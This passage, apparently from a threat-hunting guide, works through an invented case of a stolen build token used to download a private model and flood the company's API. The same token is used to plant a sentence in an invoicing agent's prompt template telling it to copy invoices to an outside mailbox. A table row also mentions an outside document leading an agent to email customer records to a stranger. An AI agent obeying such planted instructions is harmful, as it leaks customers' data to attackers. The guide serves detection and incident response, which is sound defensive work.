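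| Agent with tools | A document from outside the company made the invoicing agent email customer records to a stranger | Traces with tool arguments; the mail server's log; the customer register | Every email with customer records went to that customer's registered address |

These results refute a hypothesis only if the records are complete. If the mail server's log has a two-day gap, the hunter can't rule out a theft on those two days.

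### The hunt for a stolen build token

The rest of the example is invented. A company trains its own models and keeps them in a private repository. Each of its automated build jobs has a token that lets it download models, publish new files and send test prompts to the company's inference API. On 1 October, a hunter starts testing whether someone has stolen a build token and is using it to download a private model and call the API.

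She has no particular attacker in mind. The behaviour is a download followed by API calls, the location is the repository and the API, and the evidence is a build token reading a model that its job doesn't need. She allows three days for the hunt.

The repository's log contains 412,000 reads of private models for the 90 days from 3 July to 30 September. The analyst uses the first 60 days as the baseline and searches the September reads for combinations of identity and model that do not appear in it. She then removes any that match an approved deployment.

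```
reads = downloads of private models, 3 July to 30 September

known = every (identity, model) pair read before 1 September
new   = every (identity, model) pair read since 1 September
        that is not in known

for each pair in new:
    if no deployment record names this identity and this model,
       with an approval date before the pair's first read:
        show identity, model, time of first read,
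             number of files, network addresses
```

Of the 37 new pairs, 34 match a deployment record. The query requires the record to have been approved before the first read, because otherwise someone could explain a suspicious download by filing the paperwork afterwards. Counting pairs has reduced 412,000 reads to three cases, so by Fetterman's test a statistical model isn't worth building.

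The query can't find a theft that began before September, because the thief's reads would be in the baseline. The hunter could check the older pairs against deployment records too, but many of those jobs predate the company's current record-keeping. She adds the idea to the team's list of future hunts instead of extending this one. Marrone recommends this in *Key Threat Hunting Deliverables with PEAK*, because following each new question immediately would delay the original hunt.

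### Three cases, three outcomes

The job build-ocr first read the three files of a small receipt-scanning model on 8 September. Another job, build-scans, had read the same files every night until 7 September. Both used the same build server. The configuration history shows that an engineer renamed the job on 8 September, and he confirms it. The deployment record still has the old name, so the query found no match for the new one. The hunter closes the case as harmless.

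The build-speech token had only ever been used from the build servers, and only to read speech models. At 02:10 on Saturday 19 September, somebody used it to download all 120 files of contracts-xl, the company's most valuable model, while connecting from a hosting company's address. No speech build was running at the time. Later that morning, API calls with the token rose from about 200 a day to 9,400, most of them from the same outside address.

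The engineer who owns the job knows of no new server that could explain the address and no larger set of tests that could explain the calls. The company also doesn't allow build tokens outside its own servers, so the hunter treats the theft as confirmed. She still doesn't know whether the person using the token is an outsider or an employee with a rented server.

The remaining token, build-archive, was used to read 14 of the 40 files of a retired model on 11 September. The repository's log contains only the address of a proxy that every machine in the company shares. The proxy's own log would have identified the machine, but nobody had turned on logging. A build did run at that hour, but its record doesn't list the models it fetched. The token wasn't used for any API calls, which is weak evidence against theft because a thief might want only the files.

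The hunter leaves this case open because she has found no evidence that anyone stole the retired model but can't show that nobody did. The SANS Institute draws a similar distinction when it asks organisations whether they could prove that nobody tampered with their files or could only say they had found no evidence of it. The team replaces the token as a precaution and keeps the surrounding records past their usual deletion date in case new information turns up.

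### Responding to the theft

Bianco advises hunters to escalate a likely intrusion to the incident response team immediately. Marrone adds that they should first gather basic facts, such as the user, the machine and the surrounding activity. So before finishing her report, the hunter sends the responders the token's name, the outside address and the times.

Published advice differs on whether the next step should be to preserve evidence or contain the attack. The Coalition for Secure AI's *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025) recommends making forensic copies before containment. It also advises keeping the model's original outputs, since running the same prompt again may give a different answer. For the most severe incidents involving agents, Microsoft's published workflow is to stop the agent and isolate it from the network before examining the logs. Guidance from the Isle of Man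 Cyber Security Centre also prioritises stopping harm in progress.

Whether the responders save evidence or revoke the token first depends on how much harm a delay would do. The download finished 12 days ago, and at the current rate, 15 more minutes would allow about 100 more API calls. The responders use those 15 minutes to copy the repository, API and build logs to locked storage, along with a list of the token's permissions and active sessions. Then they revoke the token. If the thief were still downloading contracts-xl, the responders would block the transfer first and accept the loss of some evidence.

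Revoking the token may not end temporary sessions that the thief has created with it, so the responders end those separately. They also need to find out how the thief got the token. They find that the build job had been printing it in a log that 200 employees could read, and would have printed a replacement there the next night. After an intrusion into its own systems, Hugging Face closed the flaws that had let the attacker in, rebuilt the compromised servers, and began replacing secrets more widely as a precaution.

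Next, the responders search every log for the token and the outside address. The address might reveal other stolen tokens, but they find none. When they search for the token, they find that somebody used it on 22 September to publish a new prompt template for the invoicing agent. The template has an added sentence that tells the agent to send a copy of every invoice to an outside mailbox.

They quarantine the template by moving it to a store that no program can load from, and restore the last approved version. Deleting the template would destroy evidence. They also have to check any notes that the agent has saved to its memory since 22 September, and any caches, because a server may still hold the altered copy. These steps don't recover contracts-xl, and the company has to assume that the thief still has a working copy.

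Meanwhile, the invoicing agent is running with the altered template and has sent 340 of 600 invoices. Stopping it abruptly could leave an invoice marked as sent when it wasn't, or cause the agent to send it twice after a restart. Letting it finish would expose another 260 customers. For incidents at the second-highest severity level, Microsoft suggests disabling the affected tool or making the agent read-only. The Isle of Man guidance suggests similar limits, human approval for actions that could do serious harm, and reversible containment.

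The responders disable send_email, which stops the leak at once. They save the session's trace, end the session, and compare the trace with the mail server's log to find out which invoices went out. They could have let the agent finish a harmless task, such as sorting old invoices into folders. If it had been halfway through moving records between databases, they might have needed an engineer to bring it to a safe stopping point.

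### Turning the result into permanent changes

Bianco's *Turning Hunts Into Detections with PEAK* ranks the possible detections by how little human attention they need. From lowest to highest, the levels are reports that list individual events for an analyst to read, dashboards, programs that analyse the records, and rules that raise alerts automatically. A team should choose the highest level that gives reliable enough results.

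The hunt produces a detection at each end of this scale. The company allows build tokens only on its build servers, so it can write a simple rule that raises an alert whenever somebody uses one from any other address. The rule would have caught the theft at 02:10 on 19 September if the alert had reached someone on a Saturday night.

New pairs of identity and model are a weaker sign, so the team runs that query every morning and puts any pair without a deployment record in the analysts' queue. September's results suggest about three cases a month, compared with 37 without the check against deployment records, though one month is too little data to rely on.

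Because of the open case, the hunter asks the network team to turn on the proxy's log and keep it for 90 days, and to have the proxy pass on the original machine's address in the X-Forwarded-For header. Zenity Labs suggests the same header for recording the addresses of people who use agents. The proxy must overwrite any value the machine supplies, or an intruder could enter a false address. The hunter also asks for build records to include the models each job fetches.

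The team also revises the baseline. It links build-ocr to its old name and adds the case to a list of known harmless anomalies. Bianco recommends keeping such a list so that later hunters don't investigate the same anomalies again. The team then removes the thief's reads from the history. Otherwise, build-speech and contracts-xl would be a known pair in October, and the daily query would ignore a second theft with the same token name.

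Finally, the hunter writes up the queries and results in enough detail for a colleague to repeat the hunt. In *Measuring Hunting Success with PEAK*, Bianco suggests counting the detections a hunt creates or improves and the gaps it identifies, then tracking how many of those gaps get closed. He considers the number of incidents found a poor measure of success, because hunters don't control when attackers act.

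### Testing a hunt with planted cases

Many hunts find no intruder. *How to measure threat hunting effectiveness*, from the security company Expel, reports that threat intelligence and hunting teams found only 2% of the incidents the company investigated in 2025. Bianco gives the example of a hunter who sets a three-day limit and concludes that if nothing malicious turns up, "it's probably not happening". How reliable that conclusion is depends on how well the hunter searched.

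Suppose the hunter had thought there was a 5% chance of a theft in September. If p is that probability and r is the chance that her hunt would find a theft, the probability of a theft after an empty result is:

p(1 − r) / (p(1 − r) + 1 − p)

The probability falls from 5% to about 0.5% if r = 0.9, but only to about 4.5% if r = 0.1. If a mistake prevents the query from ever matching anything, the probability stays at 5%. The hunter sees the same empty result in all three cases.

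A team can learn about r by planting cases and checking whether the search finds them. One method is to insert invented records into the log. *Synthetics* (Hutelmyer, 2022) describes sending such records through the normal alerting system at regular intervals. Each record carries a tag so that software can route the resulting alert away from analysts. If no alert appears within a set time, the test fails. Google Cloud's *Use event simulation for detection coverage evaluation* describes a similar way to test rules in production. Teams can also replay recordings of earlier attacks, which Splunk publishes for this purpose.

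An invented record tests the query and the alerting system, but not whether a real theft would leave a record. If the company had not turned on read logging for one of its storage regions, the test could pass even though a real download there would go unrecorded. The team therefore also needs live tests, in which a staff member downloads a dummy model with a test token. The table shows what the two new detections would find.

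| Live test | Daily list of new pairs | Alert on outside addresses |
|---|---|---|
| A model new to the token, from outside | Found | Found |
| The token's usual model, from outside | Missed | Found |
| A model new to the token, from a build server | Found | Missed |
| The token's usual model, from a build server | Missed | Missed |
| Any model, from a region without read logging | Missed | Missed |

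The team needs host or outbound traffic records to catch a thief who takes a build server's usual models from the server itself. It also has to turn on read logging in the region that lacks it. After the tests, it must remove the dummy downloads from the baseline.

A test should also record how high the hunt ranks each planted case and how much work it takes to find, because an analyst may never reach a case far down the list. Active Countermeasures' *Threat Simulation Overview and Setup* warns that a real threat may be 27 pages down a list of possible ones. A small number of tests also leaves recall uncertain. If the hunt finds all 10 planted thefts, its true recall for thefts of that kind could still be as low as about 74%, at 95% confidence. Recall could be much lower for methods that nobody thought to plant.

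A test result can also go out of date. Hutelmyer points out that a log field may be renamed after the team has written its rule. Planting a test case every week would reveal a rule broken in this way within seven days.
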